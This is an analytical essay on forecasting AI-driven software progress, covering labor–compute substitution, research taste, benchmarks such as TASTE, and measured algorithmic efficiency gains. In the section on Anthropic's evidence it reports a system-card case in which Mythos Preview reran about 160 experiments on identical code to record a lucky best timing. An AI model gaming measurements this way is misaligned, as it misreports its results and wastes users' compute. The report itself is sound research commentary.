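The two predictions differ by only 6% at twofold uplift, too little for any realistic measurement to separate them, but a reasonably careful measurement could do so at tenfold uplift. Tenfold is at or slightly above the higher estimates for Anthropic in late 2026, so this evidence may soon be available, at least to Anthropic.

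Above-trend growth in experiment compute could still spoil the test. If a lab with σ = 0.5 had doubled its experiment compute relative to trend, a tenfold uplift would make its software progress 3.6 times as fast, almost exactly what σ = 1 predicts with no extra compute.

The weight on labor causes the same problem. With σ at 0.5 and a weight of 0.8, a tenfold uplift also gives a speedup of 3.6. In this case, a second measurement at a different uplift would help. At twofold uplift, the high-weight model predicts a speedup of about 1.7, compared with 1.46 for σ = 1. At hundredfold uplift, it predicts only 4.8, compared with 12.6.

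### Randomized compute budgets

A randomized trial could measure σ without waiting for uplift to rise. Whitfill and Wu plan such trials, and Cunningham and colleagues propose varying both labor and experiment compute. Such a trial needs at least four groups: one with normal resources, one with more labor, one with more compute, and one with more of both.

If σ is 1, the gain from increasing both equals the gain from labor multiplied by the gain from compute. If the inputs are complements, increasing both does better than that. With a labor weight of 0.55 and no penalty for parallel work, these are the predicted speeds when the resources increase tenfold:

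| Group | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the labor | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Ten times the compute | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Ten times both | 10 | 10 |

The comparison doesn't require knowing the weight on labor in advance, and a penalty for parallel work doesn't bias it at σ = 1. But the changes in labor and compute have to be large. If the lab only doubled each, the gain from increasing both would exceed the product of the separate gains by just 12% when σ is 0.5, and natural differences between research teams would probably hide that.

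Giving some teams ten times the staff and compute would be extremely expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labor in place of human labor, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The survey would cost almost nothing, but σ could be estimated only if the managers' answers were accurate to within a few percent. Asking about tenfold changes would produce larger differences, though managers would have less experience with changes that large.

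Another problem with experiments on AI agents is that current agents may be limited by their own abilities. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex eight research tasks and reran them on much faster chips, with three trials per task. An automated reviewer's average score for the resulting papers fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. The paper concludes that poor experiment design, not a shortage of compute, held the agent back.

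That result is weak evidence about whether compute would limit better researchers. When two inputs are strong complements, adding more of the abundant one achieves nothing, so an agent that designs bad experiments would gain little from faster chips even if σ were close to zero. To learn about σ, the researchers would also have had to vary the quality or quantity of labor.

Cunningham and colleagues also cite a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly leveled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors needed about $2,500 for each 1% speedup, and their returns diminished more slowly. The agents' spending covered experiments as well as the cost of running the AI, so a shortage of experiment compute probably doesn't explain the plateau.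 More copies of the same AI may instead run out of ideas, which would be a different reason why AI labor is a poor substitute for experiments.

Labs could provide evidence on σ by publishing how they divide research compute between running AI researchers and running experiments. As AI labor gets cheaper, the share of compute a lab devotes to it should rise if AI labor and experiments are substitutes, and fall if they're complements. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This isn't good evidence for a high σ, because the share started very low and AI coding had only recently become useful. A continued rise after AI was doing most of the coding would be stronger evidence.

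### Whether small experiments predict large ones

The choice between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates depends on whether labs need near-frontier experiments. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* likewise treats the transfer of algorithmic improvements from small models to large ones as a crux for a software intelligence explosion. If a lab can learn as much from experiments a thousandth the size, it can run a thousand times as many with the same compute. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed gain of this kind doesn't change the conditions for an explosion, but AI researchers who kept getting better at extrapolating from small experiments would keep easing the compute bottleneck.

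Many researchers have found small experiments unreliable. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trace much of the problem to poor tuning of hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that researchers choose before training. They fitted scaling laws, which predict a model's error from its size and training data, to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters, then tested the predictions on models with up to 268 million. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they found no usable law. With 64, the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it accurately predicted the larger models' error.

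Small models need more tuning than large ones because fewer settings work well for them. About 8% of random settings came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. The extra runs take relatively little compute, since one training run with a billion parameters uses as much as 65,536 runs with 4 million parameters.

As a test case, Lourie and colleagues revisited where to put the normalization layers in a transformer, which keep the signals inside it at a stable scale. The field had taken nearly three years to settle this question. Their small experiments supported the accepted answer and used about as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter training runs.

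This gives some support to the view that labor can replace compute, because AI agents could do large amounts of exhaustive tuning and careful analysis. But Lourie and colleagues knew the accepted answer beforehand, and their extrapolations alone didn't settle the question, since one way of fitting the laws had the losing design perform better at large enough sizes. Small errors grow quickly beyond the sizes tested, and even the largest test model was tiny by the standards of frontier labs.

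The method also works only when the training data stay fixed. Two models trained on different data can have the same error but different capabilities, so the error is no longer a good guide to which model is better. If most software progress comes from better data, as some researchers believe, this is a serious limitation.

A stronger test would be for a lab to choose a set of improvements using only small experiments, record its predictions, and then try all the improvements in a frontier-scale run. A high success rate would favor the raw-compute version of the model and a faster takeoff. If most of the gains disappeared at large scale, the near-frontier version would be much more plausible. Even that result might not apply to a lab with fixed compute, which might look for different algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues point out that labs have been searching for algorithms that suit ever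 larger training runs.

### The record of labs with little compute

Outsiders can't run these experiments, but they can watch organizations that already have many researchers per chip. *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* counts it as strong evidence if academic groups with a few GPUs, or Chinese labs under effective export restrictions, keep making large contributions to algorithmic progress. The same goes if optimizers (the procedures that adjust a model during training) developed in small projects also work in large ones. The post gives medium weight to labs using better talent to make up for having less compute than their competitors, as it says Anthropic has done in recent years.

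This record of discoveries by smaller groups is hard to interpret. A frontier lab may have made the same discovery earlier and kept it secret. The smaller group's success would still show that the discovery didn't require much compute, but it would add nothing to overall progress. A lab with little compute can also catch up by copying published methods or training on a stronger model's outputs. To count as evidence for a high σ, the lab's contribution should be new and should improve models at the frontier.

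The post's other strong test is whether AI progress keeps accelerating once the supply of chips approaches its limits. Labs' AI labor would then keep growing while their compute grew much more slowly, which is close to the situation the models describe. Researchers would still need to check that individual labs weren't moving chips from serving customers to running experiments.

One commenter on the post objects that none of this would reveal much about a later takeoff. A software explosion might depend on a mental ability that humans can hardly increase but AI eventually can, such as drawing good conclusions from far fewer experiments. Early AI labor could then hit a compute bottleneck that later systems would escape. The post's author replies that AI labor early in a takeoff will probably resemble large-scale human labor, so weak returns at that stage would make the acceleration less likely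 to start.

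## Whether better research taste can replace running experiments

A lab that is short of compute can still speed up if it wastes fewer experiments. The AI Futures Model defines research taste as the value a lab gets from each experiment, scaled so that the median researcher at a leading lab has a taste of 1. Research effort is taste multiplied by experiment throughput, which depends on coding labor, experiment compute and σ.

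### How choosing well stands in for compute

Suppose one research idea in ten works. A lab that picks ideas at random will get about ten successes from 100 experiments. The table shows how many it gets if someone with better judgment picks the ideas. Accuracy is the chance of choosing correctly between an idea that works and one that doesn't. The last column assumes the person's impressions of good and bad ideas follow two overlapping bell curves.

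| Accuracy | Successes when choosing the better of two ideas | Successes when choosing the best 1% of a large pool |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 10 | 10 |
| 60% | 12 | 22 |
| 77% | 15 | 59 |
| 90% | 17 | 92 |
| 100% | 19 | 100 |

With a large pool of proposals, an accuracy of 77% makes 100 experiments as productive as 590 random ones. AI can easily write thousands of proposals, so the last column is probably the better guide to automated research.

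The gain in this example cannot exceed tenfold, because at that point every experiment works. If half of a lab's experiments already worked, perfect taste would only double its successes. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that better selection could make AI 1,000 times as productive as top researchers. That would require either that top researchers' experiments almost never succeed or that a few experiments are worth far more than an ordinary success. The Transformer was probably worth that much, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, notes that such ideas arrive years apart.

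In the AI Futures Model, extra compute has diminishing returns, so better taste is worth more than the count of successes suggests. At the median settings, even a lab with unlimited coding labor would need about eight times the experiment compute to match a fourfold improvement in taste. The model's upper limit on taste is another guess.

### The two numbers behind the forecast

The first number is the gap in research taste between researchers. Lifland currently estimates that taste at the 99.9th percentile is four times the median, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.6.

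Luck alone could produce a similar gap in the surveys behind this estimate. Suppose 100 researchers with identical taste each run ten experiments, and each experiment has a 10% chance of success. The typical researcher will have one success and the luckiest will probably have four. Colleagues who judged them by results would conclude that the best researcher had four times the taste of the median. Real researchers have longer track records, but a lab runs few very large experiments, and those may affect reputations the most.

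The second number is how much AI taste improves when effective compute doubles. In the December 2025 version of the model, the median settings imply a 19% improvement per doubling. The August 2026 estimates raise this to about 22%. Kokotajlo's higher estimate of how fast AI crosses the human range implies about 30%, if the gap between researchers is also fourfold.

The 22% and 30% figures fall on opposite sides of an important threshold. If ideas get harder to find at the model's median rate, taste has to improve by more than about 24% per doubling of effective compute to cause a taste-only singularity. To go from the median researcher's taste to the best one's, AI needs about 120 times more effective compute at 22% and about 40 times more at 30%. With effective compute growing 13-fold a year, that takes 1.9 and 1.4 years respectively.

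An outside observer would struggle to detect the early part of that progression from a lab's overall pace. In the model, AI is assumed to take over from every researcher whose taste it exceeds, and the lab's average taste is assumed to determine the lab's progress. The next table gives the results for a fourfold gap.

| AI taste, ranked among the lab's researchers | Lab's average taste, relative to humans alone |
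|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 1.04 |
| Median | 1.13 |
| 84th percentile | 1.5 |
| 98th percentile | 2.2 |
| 99.9th percentile | 3.6 |

An AI as good as the median researcher would improve the lab's taste by only about 13%, which is smaller than the error in any existing measurement of AI progress. The large gains come later and close together, so a lab could see little benefit from AI taste for a long time and then speed up sharply. Testing taste directly would therefore give much earlier warning than tracking the pace of progress.

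Averaging taste across a lab's staff is questionable, because the best researchers often choose directions for everyone else. The lab's work may already reflect much better taste than its average researcher has. In that case, AI would contribute almost nothing until it neared the top of the human range, and matching the best researcher would help less than the table implies.

### What AI models could do in 2025

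Early studies found AI better at producing attractive ideas than at producing ideas that worked. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to spend more than 100 hours each carrying out randomly assigned ideas, some from experts and some from AI. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then scored the completed projects. Scores fell much further for the AI ideas than for the human ones, erasing the lead the AI ideas had held before they were carried out.

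Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether AI systems and human experts could tell which of two ideas from published papers had performed better on benchmarks. For ideas about language processing, an AI model that they had trained on earlier results was right 64.4% of the time, while the experts were right 48.9% of the time, about the same as guessing. OpenAI's o3, without that training, also did no better than guessing.

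The AI scores are now out of date, but the human score is still interesting. If experts can't tell from a description which of two ideas will work, while a trained model sometimes can, AI research taste may be able to get much better than human taste. The experts might have done better if they had judged ideas in their own specialties and had time to run a small test first.

### Anthropic's evidence about execution and judgment

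In April 2026, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its work mainly in engineering execution, and much less in research judgment. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview supports this view with a survey of 18 Anthropic staff, who listed taste among the model's major weaknesses compared with a fairly junior researcher. It also reports that early claims that the model had made major research contributions on its own proved overstated when Anthropic checked them. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

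One of the failures in the system card shows poor research taste. A user asked Mythos Preview to make some code run faster. After it finished optimizing, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, to get a lucky measurement that it could record as a new best. In a lab with scarce compute, an AI that behaved this way would use up compute that other experiments needed.

An outside group tested Mythos Preview on an unpublished machine learning problem whose solution depended on five key insights. It found four of them, while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement Mythos Preview's four. However, they thought the model judged its own ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. These faults and a tight time limit kept it from finding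 the fifth insight. The problem also gave quick, clear feedback, which many research problems don't.

*When AI builds itself* was more optimistic two months later, though it said humans still had an advantage in taste and judgment for now. AI has improved greatly at tasks where researchers set the goal in advance. Anthropic reports that on a standard test of making a small AI model train faster, the average speedup rose from about 3-fold for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to 52-fold for Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold.

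To test research judgment, Anthropic collected 129 moments in coding sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether each answer was better than what the researcher had done. It preferred the answer from Opus 4.5, a November 2025 model, 51% of the time, and the answer from Mythos Preview 64% of the time.

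The company deliberately chose moments when the human had erred, so a score of 51% doesn't mean that Opus 4.5 had human-level taste. The 13-point rise is more informative. It is a little more than twice its standard error, even without accounting for both models having faced the same moments. But the judge may score answers that resemble its own more highly, and no researchers of known ability answered the same questions. The rise therefore can't be converted into the standard deviations of human taste that the AI Futures Model uses.

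The company's most striking result comes from a whole research project on whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. A team of Claude agents, who designed every experiment themselves, closed 97% in a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents worked roughly ten times as many hours as two people do in a normal week, so they could have done better by trying more things rather than by choosing better experiments. People had also picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

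### Can current models judge research proposals?

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested judgment more directly. Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, experienced researchers scored them, and the benchmark uses 92 pairs in which one proposal was clearly preferred. Another researcher's scores agreed with the preferred choice 77% of the time, compared with 60% for the best AI model, Claude Fable 5.

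Even 60% may overstate the models' ability. With 92 pairs, chance alone typically shifts a score by about five percentage points. If all 19 models in the paper had guessed independently, the expected best score would have been about 60%. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are among the strongest models at agentic work, scored close to 50%.

Fable 5 also doesn't appear to have been guessing. Baig and colleagues found that its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. A score that far below chance points to a systematic bias. When two proposals addressed the same question, models gave too much weight to how directly each one answered it, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised their accuracy on those pairs by 17 points.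 Better prompts might therefore close part of the gap with humans.

The larger limitation is that nobody carried out the proposals, so the benchmark measures agreement with ten researchers who had six months to four years of safety experience. An AI with much better taste than theirs would often disagree with them and score poorly. The researchers themselves agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals. Discussing them and keeping only confident judgments raised agreement to 68%, and requiring a large difference in scores raised it to 77%.

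If the results did carry over to research on AI capabilities, they would count against a fast improvement in taste, because newer and more capable models show no clear advantage over older ones on the benchmark. The results would also count against the AI Futures Model simulations that best match METR's recent findings, since in the median simulation, AI already had the taste of a typical lab researcher in September. But the test is too small to rule out steady improvement, and the AI Futures Project raised its own estimates the same month after seeing an unpublished test of taste.

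Anthropic has not clearly revised its April statement about judgment. When it deployed Claude Fable 5.1 later in the year, it still considered the model well below its human researchers and engineers. Its position on overall pace did change. As Cotra notes, the company wrote in early November that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. In its amended securities filing of November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. That threshold depends on how fast capabilities improve, and a lab could speed that up through execution alone. Similarly, METR's finding of a doubled pace applies to well-specified tasks, where judgment about what to pursue matters least.

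### Could progress accelerate without AI taste?

Anthropic argues that better research taste could replace running experiments, because most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, and AI already does this kind of work well. If people spend nearly all their time choosing directions while AI does the rest, each person can direct far more research. Mowshowitz summarizes METR's November assessment as finding no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration, which gives the argument some support.

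Anthropic's argument is strongest while labs have compute to spare. Anthropic acknowledges that an experiment that takes almost no human time still uses compute. If AI lets researchers implement ten times as many ideas but the lab has compute to run only twice as many, it has to reject four out of every five. Taste then matters more than it did when writing the code was the slow part. The argument is a good reason to expect AI to keep speeding up research before full automation, but it is weaker support for a takeoff on a fixed stock of chips.

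### A test with equal compute budgets

A lab could measure taste separately from effort by giving AI models and researchers the same amount of compute for experiments and comparing their progress. METR's pilot on a fixed research task used part of this design, but it held working time equal instead of compute.

An equal-budget test could use unpublished problems where the goal is to train a small model to a set score with as little compute as possible. Each participant would choose an experiment, see the result and choose the next one until the budget ran out. The same AI agents would write all the code, so coding skill couldn't affect the outcome. A larger final run, which participants couldn't see in advance, would check whether the improvements were real and remove the incentive to search for results that look good by chance.

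The lab would rank the human participants beforehand, based on their earlier work, and include both median and top researchers. Some of the median researchers would get two, four or eight times the normal compute budget, to measure how much extra compute it takes to match better taste. If the best researchers on a normal budget did as well as median researchers with about eight times as much, that would fit the AI Futures Model's fourfold gap in taste. If they did only as well as median researchers with 1.5 times as much, the surveys would have greatly overestimated the gap.

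The models expect different results:

- In the AI Futures Model, each generation of AI should get more from the same budget, rising through the human range by about 22% to 30% per doubling of effective compute. The simulations that match METR's findings predict that today's best models would roughly tie with median researchers.
- Forethought's simulations, which count a smarter AI as more copies, imply that many copies of an older model, thinking for longer, should be able to match a newer one on the same budget.
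- On the compute-bottleneck view, who chooses the experiments should matter little once they are competent, and results should depend mainly on the size of the budget.
- METR's simpler model and GATE have no separate term for taste, so they make no prediction. A large and growing AI advantage would mean that both leave out an important source of acceleration.

A small piece of evidence already bears on Forethought's assumption. Of the five models Baig and colleagues tested with varying amounts of reasoning, only Fable 5 improved with more reasoning in both versions of the task. If extra reasoning usually fails to improve judgment, extra copies of a model may not help much either. The comparison would be more convincing on tasks that most of the models could do.

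The number of problems needed depends on the comparison. Suppose results on a single problem typically vary by a factor of two because of luck. Two or three problems per group would then usually be enough to distinguish median researchers from researchers with four times their taste. Distinguishing an improvement of 22% per doubling from one of 30% would take about 100 problems per model if the two AI models were three doublings apart, and about 26 if they were six doublings apart. A lab could therefore use fairly few problems to find out whether AI has reached the human range, but it would need many more to find out which side of the 24% threshold the improvement is on.

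Small, quick problems also test only part of research taste. A researcher who is good at choosing a direction for the next two years may be no better than average at choosing which experiment to run today, and no test that finishes before takeoff can measure the long-term skill well.

### If taste comes only from experiments

The most serious objection to relying on taste is that researchers acquire it by running experiments. They see many ideas succeed and fail, and form rules of thumb about which new ones are promising. On this view, taste can't replace experiments for long, because the rules become less reliable as the field moves away from the cases that produced them. A lab has to keep running experiments just to maintain its taste.

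In the AI Futures Model, by contrast, AI research taste depends on effective compute. In the model, a tenfold gain in software efficiency on a fixed set of chips improves taste by the same amount no matter how many experiments the AI has learned from. If the objection is right, taste would improve more slowly once experiment compute stopped growing, and a taste-only singularity would be much less likely.

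One way an AI could get around this is to learn from every experiment a lab has recorded, including the failures, while a person remembers only a small fraction. Wen and colleagues' trained model beat human experts after learning from just 6,000 pairs of ideas, which shows that old results contain lessons people miss. Learning from these records could give a lab a large one-time improvement. To keep improving with the same number of new experiments, AI would also have to learn more from each one than people do, or make up for weak instincts by reasoning for much longer before choosing which to run.

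The equal-budget test could measure how much this matters. A lab could give some of its AI participants its full experimental records, withhold them from others, and compare how well each group chose experiments. The test could also include research areas that emerged after an AI's training data ended. If the AI did almost as well there as in familiar areas, that would mean its taste generalizes, and a shortage of new experiments would be less of an obstacle to fast takeoff. If it did much worse, that would mean taste becomes less useful as research advances, and the supply of experiments still limits how quickly AI can develop new taste.

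## How fast algorithms improve when compute is held fixed

The evidence for rapid software progress comes from years when the compute used to train notable AI models grew about fourfold a year. If some of the measured progress depended on that growth, a feedback loop on a fixed stock of chips would run more slowly than past trends suggest. Even a lab with excellent research taste would progress slowly if its best ideas only helped in larger training runs.

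### Measuring software progress

Researchers usually measure software progress by how much less training compute it takes each year to reach the same performance. If matching last year's model takes a third of the compute, software efficiency has tripled.

The standard historical estimate, from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), is that algorithmic efficiency tripled every year. They started with a scaling law, assumed that better algorithms make each parameter and each piece of training data worth exponentially more over time, and fitted the result to hundreds of past models. According to MIT CSAIL, where some of them worked, the researchers saw no sign that algorithmic progress was speeding up or slowing down.

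The method assumes that all labs have equally good software at any given time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, mentions an argument by Parker Whitfill that dropping this assumption could make the growth rate as much as nine times lower. It also collects newer estimates, including one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. Most of them are higher than threefold.

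| Estimate | Training covered | Yearly efficiency gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | 3x | 1.5x–64x |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 3x | 2x–40x |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025, main method | Mostly pretraining | 6x | 2x–50x |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025, direct observation | Mostly pretraining | 10x | 2x–400x |
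| Scher, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 20x | 2x–200x |
| Epoch AI's best guess, 2026 | All training | 10x | 2x–50x |

The direct method is to find models that match an earlier model's capabilities with less compute. Few such models exist, so the results are noisy. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would raise efficiency more than 200-million-fold in a year.

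Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gets its 60× figure by weighting some capability levels more heavily. The median across levels is 16×. In a LessWrong discussion, Scher accepted that developers tune later models more closely to benchmarks and that test questions leak into training data over time, both of which would make the estimate too high.

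Catch-up progress is also a poor guide to takeoff speed. Much of it can come from distillation, where a developer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. But the larger model had to exist first, so distillation helps a follower much more than it helps a leading lab trying to surpass its own best model.

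None of the estimates fully covers post-training, the reinforcement learning and other training that follows the main training run. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained about as much on science and math benchmarks as they would have from ten times the compute. That could be a one-time jump, and there is too little public data to estimate a yearly trend. Anthropic has informally estimated post-training progress at threefold a year but has not published its reasoning.

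The compute needed to run a model matters too, because it determines how many automated researchers a lab can run on its chips. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year, and that better algorithms account for about a threefold fall a year once the effects of competition and cheaper hardware are removed. Such progress would give a lab with fixed compute more AI labor, but wouldn't directly make its models more capable.

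### Gains that appear only at large scale

If software efficiency grew tenfold a year, it would have risen nearly a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, even though the two models have fairly similar designs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates where such large gains come from.

Researchers removed modern components from a small Transformer and measured how much extra compute it then needed. Most individual changes gave less than a twofold gain. All the tested improvements together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap.

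They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes. The Transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at a low level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one, which takes more compute to reach. The gains from the smaller changes made to the Transformer since 2017 hardly depended on scale.

The next table shows the total gains between 2012 and 2023 at each level of training compute. The middle row comes from a later analysis, Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*.

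| Training compute (operations) | Total efficiency gain, 2012–2023 | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 20x | 1.3x |
| 10^18 | 155x | 1.6x |
| 1.3 × 10^22 (frontier in 2023) | 3,360x | 2.1x |

At the largest scale, two changes account for 88% of the gain, measured logarithmically. The Transformer contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data contributed a factor of 3.7. Everything else contributed a factor of about 2.6. Even at the 2023 frontier, then, the changes after the Transformer produced at most about a tenfold gain in six years, or under 1.5x a year, excluding gains from better data.

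Measured algorithmic progress can therefore continue after researchers stop finding better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if a lab used the same modern design every year but bought more compute, its efficiency would appear to grow 63% a year relative to an LSTM and not at all relative to a standard Transformer.

The evidence for this is only suggestive. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the frontier figures are extrapolated by about five orders of magnitude. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have scaled better. The study stops in 2023, before reasoning models, and Epoch AI points out that capabilities have since improved without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this improvement more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do.

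### What this means for a loop at fixed compute

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case. In the usual model, capability is algorithmic quality A times training compute T. In their alternative, capability is the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T. If both start at 100, capability is 10,000. Improving the algorithms tenfold on the same chips leaves capability at 10,000, while raising both tenfold makes it 100 times as high. An analyst who divided capability by compute after both rose would credit the algorithms with a tenfold gain that they couldn't have produced alone.

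Real algorithms are somewhere between the two models, but even a partial dependence would matter. Software efficiency doubles every 7.6 months if it grows threefold a year, and about every 18 months if it grows 1.6-fold. If automated research made software progress eight times as fast, the first doubling would take just under one month at the higher rate and just over two at the lower.

The dependence on scale may arise partly because labs look for algorithms that suit ever larger runs. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think rapid self-improvement may still be feasible at fixed compute if research shifts toward getting more from small training runs. Past trends can't show how productive that research would be.

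Discovering an algorithm also takes much less compute than using it at the frontier. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half would have been possible even if developers had been limited to eight H100 chips, or to the total compute used to train GPT-2. That is good evidence against a strict experiment bottleneck. But the innovations aren't equally valuable, and an idea discovered on eight chips may still need a huge training run to be useful. Gundlach and colleagues add that such ideas can look unimpressive in small tests, so a lab with little compute might discard them.

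### A public race on fixed hardware

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, comes close to an experiment with compute held fixed. Contestants use eight H100 chips to train a small language model, with about 124 million parameters, to a set level of error as fast as possible. METR (2026) counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

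That looks much faster than the historical trend partly because many early records came from applying existing research. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to ideas that contestants imported directly, 3.0 to ones they adapted, and only 1.6 to ones they invented. Gundlach compares the contest with the original GPT-2 of 2019 and finds that efficiency rose about 1.6-fold a year at fixed data and model size, almost the same as the estimate for 10^18 operations in the table above.

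The contest doesn't show smoothly diminishing returns either. The record fell to about three minutes by January 2025 and, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, stayed there until July. It then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds in three months. From July 2025 to March 2026, speed improved at a rate of roughly threefold per year. An observer in mid-2025 could have wrongly concluded that the ideas had run out.

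In the NanoGPT agent test, METR (2026) also estimated how much human work each improvement takes. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested about 16 hours per 1% speedup, and an AI judge's estimates were similar. The figure seems to have stayed roughly constant since January 2025, which surprised METR. Taken literally, this would mean that ideas aren't getting harder to find, so φ in the Jones equation is about 1. A φ of about 1 would favor a faster takeoff than the values below 1 that the models use.

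The data are much too rough to support that conclusion. Speed only doubled over the period, so if φ were 0.5, the work needed for each 1% gain would have risen by about 45%. Two interviews and an AI judge could easily miss a change of that size. The estimate also leaves out the work behind ideas that came from outside the contest.

AI agents have contributed a little. By March 2026, four records credited an agent alongside a human, and METR rated none of the four ideas as deep. One agent noticed that the code had been silently ignoring a setting for months. In METR's agent test, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains vanished when METR re-ran their final code. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements and were more cost-effective than people up to a budget of at most about $3,000. The Decoder compares that figure with an estimated $250,000 of total human effort,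 and notes that METR did not test the newer Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5.

The speedrun keeps the model's size fixed, so it can't reveal gains that appear only at larger scales. Some of its tricks may also work only at that size. Still, Gundlach found fairly similar gains when people applied the tricks to a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

### Why estimates of r fall on both sides of 1

Epoch AI's central paper-based estimate of r is highest for language models. But that estimate's range overlaps heavily with the ranges for computer vision and reinforcement learning, and values below 1 remain plausible in all three fields. Davidson and Houlden's range of 0.4 to 3.6 is similarly wide.

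We should expect estimates of r near 1 if software efficiency and research effort grow at similar rates. In their own calculation, Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple each year, which makes r exactly 1. In the next table, research effort still triples each year, and only the assumed rate of software progress varies.

| Software growth per year | Implied r |
|---|---|
| 1.6x (small scale, fixed data) | 0.43 |
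| 2.1x (2023 frontier scale, 2012–2023) | 0.68 |
| 3x (historical baseline) | 1.0 |
| 6x (Ho, Denain and colleagues) | 1.6 |
| 10x (Epoch AI's best guess) | 2.1 |

A single study's uncertainty interval of 1.5x–64x around the historical baseline corresponds to an r between about 0.4 and 3.8, which covers nearly all the values anyone has proposed.

Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold growth would therefore roughly double earlier estimates of r that assumed threefold growth. But those calculations attribute to research some gains that came from larger training runs. If the extra compute alone produced 1.63-fold growth, as in Gundlach and colleagues' example, the threefold baseline would leave 1.84-fold growth from research, and r would fall from 1 to about 0.56. Starting from tenfold growth, r would fall from 2.1 to about 1.65. This correction is probably too large for recent years, since labs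 are no longer switching from LSTMs, but it shows that r could be above or below 1 even if the measured trend doesn't change.

Epoch AI's analysis treats these issues as reasons to think a software intelligence explosion is less likely, but it still gives about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress within a year. That falls within Davidson's 10–40% range for a similar gain without more hardware, so the two estimates differ less than the arguments behind them suggest.

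### How much of the progress is better data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that developers improved their models mostly by training them on better data. They replaced raw web pages with filtered and often AI-written text, and spent heavily on human-made data. Millidge also saw signs that algorithms had begun to contribute more.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Patel and Han trained small models on different combinations of public training recipes and datasets, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10^19 operations of training compute, better data gave a 12-fold efficiency gain and better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, data contributed about twice as much as recipes.

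Patel and Han conclude that the two kinds of gain are mostly independent, but their totals suggest some overlap. Multiplying the two gains gives a 44-fold improvement, while changing both together improved efficiency only about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57x a year. That yearly rate is close to Gundlach's 1.6x, even though Gundlach held the data fixed.

The result may not apply to frontier models. Small models have little capacity to spare, so they benefit more from careful filtering, while large ones need far more text than a strict filter would leave. Better recipes also made very large training runs possible, a benefit that a small experiment can't measure. Nearly all the datasets were selected from the same archive of web pages, which developers can't keep refining forever.

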